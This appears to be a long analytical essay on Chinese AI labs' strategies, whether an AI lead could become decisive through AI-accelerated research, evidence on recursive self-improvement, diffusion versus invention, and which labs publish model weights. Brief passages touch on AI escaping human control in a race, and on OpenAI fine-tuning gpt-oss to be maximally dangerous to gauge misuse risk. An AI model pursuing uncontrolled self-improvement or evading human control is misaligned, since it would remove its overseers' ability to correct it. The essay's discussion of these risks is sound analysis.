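His economic argument is that AI is too large for any company to keep to itself. He said a company that tried would meet so much resistance that it would fail. By the same logic, a firm content with 1% of world GDP would lose to one content with 0.1%, and so on down to the point where a company can no longer support itself. He thought OpenAI had started out believing it could monopolise the market, but would face American challengers first and later Chinese ones willing to take less.

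This works if several labs can supply nearly the same thing, because a firm that asks for less wins customers only when its product is close enough to the leader's. Liang thinks several labs will be able to, and that in the end only cost, time and user experience will separate them. But Nvidia has kept a very large share of a very large market for years without a more modest rival driving it out, and Liang told the same investors that he would gladly pay a premium for its chips. Someone who expects one lab's AI to be as hard to replace as those chips has no reason to accept his conclusion.

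Liang most often described all this as "restraint", which Feng (2026), in *Low profile, high AI ambition*, called a core company vision. Liang called it a strategy of giving up some things to improve DeepSeek's odds of reaching AGI. When users poured in at Chinese New Year 2025, the company served them but did not try to become the next ByteDance, TikTok's owner. He called such opportunities small sesame seeds and said bigger ones, the watermelons, were still to come. He also said he would help Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot reproduce DeepSeek's work if they got stuck. In elsewhere's account, he added that he did not want to make enemies and that this would improve DeepSeek's own surroundings.

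Liang offers his rivals technical help, while Amodei would keep chips from his. But Liang also puts AGI first, and he defends sharing largely on the grounds that it makes AGI more likely. If openness began to hurt DeepSeek's chances, the argument from restraint would count against it, leaving only goodwill as a reason to share. His promise has also softened. In 2024 he said that DeepSeek would not turn closed. In 2026 he said it would stay open, but only that its strongest models would *probably* be open too, because he saw no benefit in closing them. He might see a benefit if DeepSeek had the world's best model.

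According to The Low Down, Liang put up 40% of the 50-billion-yuan round himself, which suggests he believes in his vision, though it also protected his control. He told investors that DeepSeek was still a company and had to survive, since the government would not give him a cent. That is hard to take literally, because Fan and Li list a state AI investment fund among the backers, along with Tencent. They also say DeepSeek may file for a stock-market listing. When an investor asked how he would balance research against public shareholders, he said he wanted both. ChinaTalk compares him with Demis Hassabis, who also believed that a profitable company could shelter pure research. Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google, had much less say than he expected, and resigned from Google in August 2026.

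### Liang's road to AI that does its own research

Liang described AI progress as a staircase in which each step builds on the one before. The step in 2025 was chain-of-thought, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. In 2026 it was agents, which carry out multi-stage tasks. He expected the next step to be continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, as people do.

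Liang explained the problem with an office example. A new employee needs about two months to learn how a company works, and after that the boss can just say "ask Xiao Wang to come over." An AI has to be told who Xiao Wang is, what his job is, where to find him and what to be careful about. It can do the task with this information, but nobody can write down everything an experienced colleague knows. Liang thinks this is why AI cannot yet replace employees, even where it already beats the best people on well-defined problems.

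Once a model can learn continually, Liang expects it to be able to develop its own successor. He puts robots last, partly because AI could then do most of the work of inventing them. He did not expect a sudden jump, and told investors that there was no critical point but that progress would be non-linear because AI would speed up AI research. When an investor asked what he hoped AGI would do if robots did not exist, he said it should build the next version of the model. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by the paid work it can do, so OpenAI and Liang's lab could disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

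Amodei and the two leaders of OpenAI also expect AI to do AI research. Amodei concludes that the leading lab might pull away. Liang expects the same acceleration but thinks the labs will stay close together, so none will earn windfall profits. He did not explain why the followers would stay so close if AI speeds up its own development. He may think that open publication and the movement of staff spread knowledge between labs, but that would keep them close only while the leading lab published its work or its knowledge leaked out.

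His stated goal is to follow closely. According to the transcript, he said China was one to two years behind the United States with a twentieth of its computing power, and he wanted to narrow the gap to three or six months with a somewhat larger fraction. He thought DeepSeek could overtake American labs in chosen areas but that doing so across the board was unrealistic. If Amodei is right about self-improving AI, a three-month gap would matter much more than it seems to.

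Liang said that Chinese chips would have struggled to replace Nvidia's in a normal market, but that export controls were forcing everybody to make them work. DeepSeek was buying chips from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, mainly to help it build up the software around them. He spoke of a "historic mission" to change people's minds about Chinese chips. But he was also buying every Nvidia chip he could get at a sensible price, and a Reuters report in The Express Tribune quotes him as hoping to buy chips cheaply enough that he would never have to make his own. He expects China to become independent in chips and is helping it do so, but this evidence suggests he would not have chosen that course.

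### Zhipu: independence as a product

Some copies of the transcript blank out the name of the lab whose openness Liang described as forced, but Huxiu's copy gives it as Zhipu. He offered no evidence, and Zhipu's history is more mixed. Its founders, who came from a laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing, released the weights of a large model in 2022, the year before DeepSeek existed. Zhipu kept its best model closed in 2024, then returned to open flagships in 2025, after DeepSeek's success. Liang's description fits the 2025 return better than the 2022 release.

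Zhipu says it wants AGI. Tang Jie, its chief scientist and a Tsinghua professor, used the company's slogan, "Making Machines Think Like Humans", as the title of his talk at a Beijing summit in January 2026. In a letter to staff that month, he said Zhipu would concentrate on basic model research again, including continual learning, so he and Liang are looking for the next advance in the same research. Zhang Peng, the chief executive, is cautious about what comes after AGI. He told reporters in September 2025 that AI might surpass people in some respects by 2030 but would probably still be far from surpassing them in everything.

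Zhipu's business depends mostly on the third aim. Its prospectus for a Hong Kong listing in January 2026 shows that most of its revenue came from installing models on customers' own machines, and the buyers were often state bodies and large companies that did not want their data to leave their premises. Zhipu offers foreign governments a similar service under the label "sovereign AI". OpenAI, which also sells to governments and so is not a neutral source, wrote in June 2025 that Zhipu's goal was to lock Chinese systems and standards into emerging markets before Western companies arrived. Even a government that runs Zhipu's model on its own computers will probably turn to Zhipu for the next version.

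Zhipu also had little choice about its independence. In January 2025 the US government put it on the Entity List, which bars companies from buying American technology without a licence. The listing made Zhipu attractive to customers who feared American sanctions, but it also made the company's chip supply less secure. An investor would have found the listing among the risks in Zhipu's prospectus.

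### Moonshot and MiniMax

Moonshot describes its work as a search for the best way to turn energy into intelligence. This is an engineering goal, with AGI as the end point, and it doesn't specify who should have the result. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, was franker than Liang about openness, telling Tencent News in early 2024 that it would probably be unreasonable for a company with a leading model to open-source it. He expected laggards to open-source their models to stir up the market, since a trailing model has little value if kept closed.

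Moonshot published the weights of its own flagship, Kimi K2, in July 2025. Yang may have changed his mind, but his 2024 theory that openness is a follower's tactic is enough to explain the decision. By July 2025 DeepSeek had made open models the standard in China, and Moonshot was trying to win back attention. The theory also implies that Moonshot would close its models if it ever led.

Unlike most of these founders, Yang has discussed the dangers of AGI. At the January 2026 summit he described asking his own model, Kimi, why people should keep developing AGI if it might threaten them. Kimi answered that stopping would mean giving up on raising the limits of human civilisation, and Yang agreed. He addressed the question directly, which Liang did not do in four hours, but he offered no plan for making AGI safe. Yang has said very little in public about ending dependence on American technology.

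MiniMax says its main aim is to spread AI. In the talk *SHF2026|Mars Xue* (Xue, 2026), a vice president of the company gives its slogan as "Intelligence with Everyone" and its goal as sharing intelligence with users around the world. Yan Junjie, the founder, went further at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, saying he was sure that AGI would arrive and serve the public. He said that several companies and their users would build it together, and that it should belong to all of them and not to any single organisation.

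Yan expected several winners because developers train models toward different goals. One model may be reliable at programming and another warm in conversation, so no single model will suit everybody. Yan added that systems combining many models reduce the advantage of having the best one, and that open models keep improving. These are good reasons to expect variety in the market, but they don't show how users would come to own anything. Subscribing to a MiniMax app gives a user no more ownership than subscribing to ChatGPT does, unless MiniMax publishes the model and the user can run it.

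MiniMax talks less about dependence. It earned most of its revenue outside mainland China before it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so it has more to lose than Zhipu if the world splits into American and Chinese halves.

### Alibaba: superintelligence on a few large clouds

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said at the company's annual cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI now looked certain but would only be the beginning, and that the final goal was superintelligence. He described three stages. First, AI learns from people by absorbing what they have written. Then it helps people by using tools and acting on their behalf, the stage he said the industry had reached. Finally, it improves itself and surpasses people, which he said would require raw data directly from the physical world and the ability to learn on its own.

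The third stage is again recursive self-improvement. Wu presented it as part of the roadmap for Alibaba, a listed company that plans to invest 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud computing. He promised that superintelligence would help to cure diseases and find new sources of energy, but he did not discuss who would control it.

Wu was also the clearest about who would own the computing infrastructure. He wanted Qwen to become the Android of the AI era, an open system on which anybody could build. He also predicted that only five or six enormous cloud platforms would survive worldwide, and he meant Alibaba to be one of them. Google gives Android away and makes money from what runs through it. Wu similarly planned to use open models to bring customers to Alibaba's cloud. Under this plan, AI models would spread widely, but a handful of companies would own the chips.

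Other Chinese founders also expect AI to have only a few makers. Liang told investors that too many Chinese companies were building basic models, and that perhaps two large ones and two small ones would be enough. Even Yan promised several makers of AGI rather than thousands. When these men talk of AI for everyone, they generally mean that everyone will use it. They differ from Altman mainly in letting users keep a copy of the model.

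Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen, was less confident than Wu about getting there first. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) covers the January summit, convened by Tang Jie and attended by leaders from Zhipu, Moonshot and Qwen. Lin put the chance that a Chinese company would lead the world within three to five years at 20% or less, and considered that optimistic. He said American labs had far more computing power and could use much of it for the next generation of research, while Chinese labs used most of theirs to serve customers. Tang warned the same audience that the gap might be widening, despite the success of Chinese open models.

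These remarks make it harder to read Chinese talk of diffusion as a choice made when a lead was also within reach. The chief executive of Lin's company wanted superintelligence, but Lin thought there was at least a four-in-five chance that someone else would lead. A founder who believes that has good reason to hope that leading does not matter very much. The founders may still be right about diffusion, but none of them has argued for it against his own interest.

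### The state's "public goods"

The Chinese state uses the phrase "public goods" more than these companies do. On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that China was committed to providing "international public goods relating to AI" (full speech in Sheehan (2026), *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*). He said AI should be a symphony and not one country's solo, and promised developing countries 5,000 training places. He mentioned open source only once, in a list of things to encourage, and did not mention AGI. Sheehan had expected a stronger endorsement if Beijing were fully committed to open models. Xi also said that AI must always stay under human control and that governments must guard against losing it, which most of the founders do not discuss. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' reactions, Kendra Schaefer reads the support for open source as a chance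 to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and expects stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release. Liang talks instead about usefulness, pride and taking a modest share, and he spoke against monopoly in May 2023, five months before Xi launched the governance initiative on which much of this speech rests. Wu and Yan sound closer to the state when they promise AI for everybody, but they are also describing their customers. The companies and the government agree for now that Chinese models should spread, though Xi has left himself room to change his mind.

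## Whether a lead could be decisive, and whether diffusion matters more

Amodei thinks AI that does AI research could let a leader pull away, in which case a lead of a few months might decide who holds power for a long time afterwards. Liang disagrees and expects the labs to stay close together. If he is right, a country may gain more from using AI widely than from building it first.

### How a lead of months could become decisive

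In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as an edge "sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination", a much higher bar than having the best model. He thought a project's chance of gaining one would depend mainly on the speed of the takeoff, his word for the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If the takeoff lasted days, the leading project would probably finish before any other had properly started, but over decades several projects would progress together. He thought either outcome was possible if it took months or a few years.

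Even a very large technical lead may not be decisive in Bostrom's sense. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders were unwilling to start a war to stop the Soviet programme, although some people, including for a time the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted Washington to threaten one. A lead is decisive only if it lets its holder do something that rivals cannot undo once they catch up, and the holder is willing to do it.

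Amodei's argument for a runaway lead begins with AI doing the research that produces the next AI. In January 2026 he wrote that this loop had already started at Anthropic, and that AI might be one or two years from building its successor on its own. A lab whose AI is better at research would then improve its AI faster and pull away from labs with worse AI. He also argues that a country without comparable AI could not defend itself against a country that had it, and asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who think ten times as fast as we do. In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls, he had written that a temporary lead could be "parlayed into a durable advantage", but that it was unclear whether a world with one dominant bloc would last.

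If capability doubles every D months and a follower reaches each level L months after the leader, the leader's capability at any moment is 2^(L/D) times the follower's. Acceleration matters so much to this argument because it shortens D, which raises this ratio even if L stays the same.

| Capability doubles every | 3-month lag | 7-month lag | 12-month lag | 24-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 2 times | 4 times |
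| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2.2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 2 months | 2.8 times | 11 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

Epoch AI, a research institute, has put the average Chinese lag at about seven months. If capability doubles once a year, that is a modest disadvantage, which lower prices or better engineering might offset. If it doubles every two months, a follower seven months behind has less than a tenth of the leader's capability. At that rate, even the three-month gap that Liang reportedly aims for would leave DeepSeek with about a third of the leader's capability.

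A serious weakness of the formula is that nobody agrees on what to count. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in March 2025 that the length of software task a model could finish was doubling about every seven months. By that measure, a lab seven months behind has models that can finish tasks half as long. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that the cost of a given quality of model was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, the same lab would pay less than half what the leader paid for the same model, which is an argument for following. Nobody knows how to convert either measure into military strength.

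The formula also assumes that the follower's lag stays constant. Acceleration would then make the leader's advantage at any moment larger, but the follower would still reach every level seven months later. The leader would have seven months to do something permanent, such as finding a way to disable a rival's nuclear weapons. Anyone who thinks no such move exists can accept the figure of 11 and still deny that the lead is decisive. The argument for a runaway lead is stronger if only the leader speeds up, because the lag then grows.

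### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Labs and researchers use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" loosely. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), in its *Technical primer* of November 2026, reserves it for full automation with no human intervention. No lab has reported achieving this. AISI describes AI agents that write code, fix research infrastructure, run experiments and sometimes propose ideas, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. AISI thinks progress could slow down as well as speed up.

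OpenAI published measurements of its own agents on 18 November 2026 in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

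These gains are large for seven months, but they are in completed tasks, and the slowest parts of a research project limit its overall speed. If AI did 46% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would finish 1.85 times as fast. The speedup grows steeply only as the human share of the work approaches zero, and OpenAI's agents were still failing at most of the longer tasks.

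In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), although AI was automating some parts of the work. Decrypt reported that month that about 88% of code changes at the lab still needed a human to steer or contribute. In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two accounts are consistent if Kavukcuoglu meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug models, which falls well short of AISI's definition. An executive explaining a faster launch schedule also has more reason to credit a remarkable technology than the staff who write a safety report.

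The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, interviewing employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

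METR's public evidence rests mostly on one index, Anthropic's version of a scale that Epoch AI built by combining scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

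Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. That reason is consistent with Anthropic's belief in a lead, since a company that expected rivals to learn everything soon anyway would have less reason to hide it. But the redaction also prevents outsiders from checking the best evidence for the claim on which Anthropic's policy depends. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

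Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help researchers must be getting if Anthropic's progress really has doubled. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. The calculation goes like this:

1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the algorithmic improvements that make each chip go further. If both used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
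2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and also compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers need to do four to nine times as much work.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so today's figure must be higher still, perhaps ten times.

Anthropic employees informally estimated a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's result. The match is weak evidence, because Cotra says the figure could be substantially higher or lower, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

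Owen and Bye (2026), writing for Epoch AI, found much less when they tested invention directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They asked recent frontier models to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In the original technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the original technique's gain. This is an early result from a test of only one technique.

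Both findings can be true. AI can save researchers a lot of time on code and experiments before it has good research ideas of its own. But while people still supply the ideas, a lab with better AI may not pull away, because a rival's researchers may have a better idea or read about one.

Cotra's square root also puts a lab that is short of chips at a disadvantage. Liang reportedly said that China had a twentieth of America's computing power. With the same number of equally good researchers, a lab with a twentieth of the experimental compute would find new algorithms at about 22% of the rate. If Chinese labs depended only on their own discoveries, they should have fallen much further behind than seven months. They have probably stayed close by learning from others, through published papers, distillation and people who change jobs. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is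 here* (2026) reports one such job change in America, by Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, who left to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI.

If Anthropic moved at twice the old pace from October 2025 while a follower kept to the old pace, a seven-month lag would have grown to 19 months in one year. At 1.4 times the old pace, the rate METR found across all developers, it would have grown to about 12 months. If Chinese labs are still only a few months behind, either they have sped up too or the acceleration is smaller than METR thinks.

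### What it means to lead

Critics complain that advocates of a lead rarely define "leading in AI". One country may have the best model, another the most users, and a third the army that uses AI best, so American policy could succeed by one measure and fail by another. Anthropic partly concedes the point by listing four fronts of competition.

A supporter of the runaway argument can reply that the only lead that matters is having the AI that is best at AI research. That definition is clear, but such a lead is very hard to observe, because labs use their strongest models in-house before releasing them, if they release them at all. Mowshowitz points out that, judging by public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, but that its internal models make this hard to defend. METR's testers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in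 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

A government that wanted to give up part of its lead would therefore have to guess how long the lead was. Its rival would also have to guess, and might badly overestimate or underestimate it.

### Spending part of the lead on safety

Amodei gave ChinaTalk an example of the safety margin. If the United States were two years ahead of China, it could perhaps use six months of that lead to make its AI safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, each would have to worry both that the other's AI was unsafe and that the other would dominate it, which he said would leave no good options. He also said the plan might be futile.

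Amodei also saw a trade-off in how a country gets such a lead. Speeding up leaves it less time to be careful, while holding its adversary back does not, so he favoured export controls. American opponents of AI regulation often say that if the United States slows down, China will overtake it. Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct" for as long as the two are close, and he wanted a lead large enough for the United States to slow down without being overtaken.

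In his example, six months of safety work takes a quarter of the lead and leaves 18 months. With a seven-month lead, the same work would leave one month, and a quarter of the lead would allow only about seven weeks of work. The six months were an illustration, and nobody has shown how long it takes to make powerful AI safe. But if that figure is roughly right, a leader seven months ahead would need to know the size of its lead to within about four weeks, and nobody can measure it that well. Even a 12-month lead, the lower end of Anthropic's goal for 2028, would leave only six months.

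Faster progress makes it harder to decide whether to pause. In a six-month pause, the leader forgoes a 1.4-fold gain in capability if capability doubles every year, and an eightfold gain if it doubles every two months. AISI warns that such speed-ups could outpace efforts to measure capabilities and test safeguards, so the leader would be especially tempted to skip a pause at the time it most needed one. AI might also speed up safety research, which would let the leader get more of it done in six months than is possible today, but only if AI is good at the judgements that people still make.

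A country may be seven months ahead while its best lab is only weeks ahead of its nearest domestic competitor, so the best lab cannot use the country's lead to slow down on its own. Amodei's answer was that one law can bind all American companies, but not both American and Chinese ones. In September 2026 OpenAI's Pachocki called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI had just published an account of how it was using AI to speed up its research. Pachocki may well be sincere, but his appeal fits Amodei's point that companies find it hard to slow down without a rule that binds their competitors.

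The timing also weakens Amodei's example. He told ChinaTalk that the critical period would be 2026 or 2027, or 2030 at the latest, and that it was "almost irrelevant" that Chinese chips might catch up in 10 to 15 years. By late 2026 the period he named had begun, and the two-year lead in his example did not exist.

### Racing, and the dangers of being ahead

Tegmark objected to Amodei's entente on the grounds that a race would end in AI that nobody controls. Amodei's best reply is that a race does not depend on America's choice. He told ChinaTalk that the US and China are in "Hobbesian international anarchy", with no authority above them to enforce a deal, and he expected both to build AI as fast as they could by default. He thought treaties might make things 10% safer and that the world should accept that gain. In his view, only very strong evidence that AI threatened everyone would achieve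 more, and he told people who want a pause that their first task should be to produce it.

Amodei and Tegmark disagree about what Beijing would do if Washington held back. Amodei assumes that China would carry on. Tegmark wants each government to restrict AGI out of self-interest, since a ruling party that prizes control has as much to lose from uncontrollable AI as anyone. Xi's July 2026 statement that AI must always stay under human control fits Tegmark's view, but he gave up nothing by making it. Amodei also reported little Chinese interest in the American government's early talks on AI safety, though he was not present at them. Neither man can prove his case unless a government tries holding back, which none has been willing to do.

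A lead could also provoke the conflict it is supposed to prevent. The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that a state may prefer to fight while it still has a chance if it expects a rival to become much stronger and cannot trust the rival's promises about how it will behave then. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang applied similar reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that a state which saw a rival close to dominance would sabotage the rival's AI project, for instance with cyberattacks on its datacentres, and they think this threat could deter all states from seeking dominance.

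A longer lead strengthens the safety argument because it leaves more time for care. It also strengthens this objection, because it gives the country behind more reason to act before the gap becomes permanent. Amodei's offer to share AI's benefits is meant to reduce that incentive, but it would do so only if Beijing believed that a coalition with military superiority would keep its word.

The best reply is that China has reason to strike only if its leaders believe a rival could gain a runaway lead, and there is little sign that they do. Xi spoke of AI as a tool for development, and Liang told his investors that there was no critical point. A government that expects a rival's better model to be cheap and common within a year does not need to bomb a datacentre. But Western labs are publicly arguing that the leader may pull away for good, and this reply becomes weaker if they persuade Beijing.

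### Why adoption may matter more than invention

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the best-developed case that being first is overrated. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, which keep improving, have uses in most industries, and require those industries to reorganise before they benefit. Ding argues that a country's lasting gains come from spreading such a technology through its whole economy, which takes decades, rather than from dominating a new industry and collecting its profits before others copy it, as the usual theory holds. He says this depends most on having many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to local needs, not just a few brilliant inventors.

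He tests the two theories on three industrial revolutions:

- Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Ding gives more weight to the spread of iron machinery across many trades than to Britain's famous cotton industry. France had excellent elite scientists, but Britain had more mechanics.
- The United States overtook Britain before the First World War, although Germany led in new industries such as chemicals. American firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through much of manufacturing, and American colleges trained mechanical engineers in large numbers.
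- Japan seemed likely to overtake the United States in the 1980s, when its companies dominated consumer electronics and important parts of the chip industry. American businesses adopted computers more widely, and American universities trained more people to program them. Japan never caught up in overall productivity.

If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, a seven-month lead in the best model would hardly matter. The economic historian Paul David showed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) how long adoption can take. Electric power stations opened in the early 1880s, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Productivity rose strongly only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their factories around many small motors instead of one big steam engine.

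Three cases is a small sample, and each has other explanations. The United States had a vast home market and abundant resources, and Japan suffered a financial crash in the early 1990s and then an ageing workforce. Scholars also choose which technology was the general-purpose one after they know who won. Ding's statistical comparison of countries adds support by linking training in software engineering with faster adoption of computers, but it covers only one technology. His theory also explains which country grows richest over several decades, and was not meant to predict who would win a confrontation in 2028.

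Ding's argument also doesn't support everything that people now call diffusion, because he means adoption inside a country's own economy. When DeepSeek publishes a model, firms in Ohio can adopt it as easily as firms in Hangzhou, and the country with more spare chips and capable engineers will gain more from it. In a 2023 article on what he calls China's "diffusion deficit", Ding argued that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy. If he is right, releasing free models could strengthen America, and a Chinese lab would need some reason other than national power to publish its work.

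### Whether AI will spread like electricity

A strong reply to Ding from those who think a lead could be decisive is that his theory assumes an ordinary technology. Factories had to wait for people who knew how to redesign them around electric motors, but the powerful AI that Amodei describes could do the redesign itself. A country that had it could start more copies of the model instead of spending thirty years training engineers. Adoption might then take a few years, and the country that had the AI first would also be the first to adopt it.

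This reply holds only if AI can replace skilled workers as well as help them. Liang's story about the new employee who needs two months to learn how an office works is a reason to doubt that such AI is close. The copies would also need access to company records, permission to act, and often somebody to move physical things. Amodei allows for this in his definition of powerful AI, which he says may have to wait for the physical world to respond. Even if a model designs a better turbine in an afternoon, a factory still has to build it and a regulator may have to approve it.

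States face similar delays. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CNAS, explains how the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence as AGI develops. Both possibilities deserve equal attention. A private company, not the American government, would probably own the first AGI, and the two might disagree about its use. The armed forces would have to trust it, buy it and change how they fight. AGI could also weaken the country that had it first. For example, it could put many people out of work faster than the country's politics could cope with, while a rival learned from its mistakes and adopted a slightly older model more smoothly.

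Some uses of AI need very little diffusion. A small team with an AI that finds software flaws can break into a rival's networks without any change to the wider economy, and a government can point a surveillance model at cameras it already owns. A short lead would matter most in these cases, which are the ones that worry Amodei. Raising productivity in hospitals, farms and factories requires far more people to change how they work, so Ding's evidence is a better guide there.

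If AI learns to install itself, a country could make up for a shortage of engineers by running more copies of a good model. Its supply of chips would then limit adoption as well as research.

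## What the labs release and what they withhold

To run more copies of a good model, a country needs both chips and the model itself. By December 2026 most of the leading Chinese labs had published the weights of flagship models, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had published smaller models or nothing. The exceptions are better evidence of motives than the general pattern, because a belief that a whole country supposedly shares cannot explain why two of its companies behave differently.

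| Lab | Weights published | Weights withheld | Terms and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1, V4, V4.1-Flash | No flagship since R1 | MIT licence for R1 and V4.1-Flash, at launch |
| Zhipu | Flagships since 2025, including GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | Its 2024 flagship | Free to download |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, K3, K3.1 Pro | Models before K2 | K3 and K3.1 Pro: 11 or 12 days after launch; seeks a share of hosts' revenue |
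| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5, Qwen 3.8 Max | Qwen 3 Max, the strongest Qwen 3.6 | Seeks a share of hosts' revenue from Qwen 3.8 Max |
| MiniMax | Text models, including M2.5 | Hailuo video models (through 2025) | Free to download |
| ByteDance | Smaller models, such as Seed-OSS | Doubao | Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, for Seed-OSS |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | Every flagship since GPT-3 | Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss |
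| Google | Gemma | Gemini | Gemma is free to download |
| Meta | Llama, through 2025 | Muse Spark (2026) | Llama's licence made the largest companies ask permission |
| Anthropic | None | Every Claude model | Only selected partners could use Mythos at first |

### The Chinese labs

DeepSeek has the most consistent record of open releases. In January 2025 it launched R1, the reasoning model that made it famous, with its weights, a paper on the training method and the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the work. The paper also described methods that the team had tried without success, which competitors usually keep to themselves. The technology publisher O'Reilly (2026) recorded an open-weight preview of V4 in the spring. V4.1-Flash followed in September with 552 billion parameters (the trained numbers that make up the weights), according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with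 $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026). DeepSeek updated it in October. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) thought the MIT licence notable because other developers' licences seemed to be getting "more bespoke and exclusionary".

Moonshot launches its models before releasing their weights. It launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the weights on 27 July, a day early (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). It launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights for 4 November. TechNode confirmed the release on 5 November (*Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot also wants a share of the revenue when another company hosts its model and sells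 access, and that Alibaba has copied the idea.

Alibaba has switched several times between publishing its models and withholding them. It sold Qwen 3 Max only through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model running on the company's own machines. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, lists Qwen 3.5 among the open releases of February 2026. Alibaba then kept the strongest Qwen 3.6 behind its API, and went back to publishing with Qwen 3.8 Max. Chinese media reported a dispute inside the company in January 2026, in which the technical team wanted to publish everything and managers gave more weight to API revenue. Cheung and Wang say the dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud.

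Zhipu's GLM-5.2 became the first Chinese language model to rank among the world's top three on leading benchmarks (Shen, *South China Morning Post*, 2026). The weights of its successor, GLM-5.3, were public by 22 October (*China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, EconoTimes, 2026). ByteDance, the largest holdout, published a 36-billion-parameter model in August 2025 but keeps its main Doubao models, which power China's most popular chatbot, closed.

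### The American labs

OpenAI released the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, two days before it launched GPT-5. The larger one performed about as well as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models at the time. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to find out what an attacker might do with the weights. They concluded that even this version remained below the company's "high" risk threshold.

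Google keeps Gemini closed and publishes Gemma, a family of much smaller models. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes Gemma 4 as one of the notable open releases of spring 2026.

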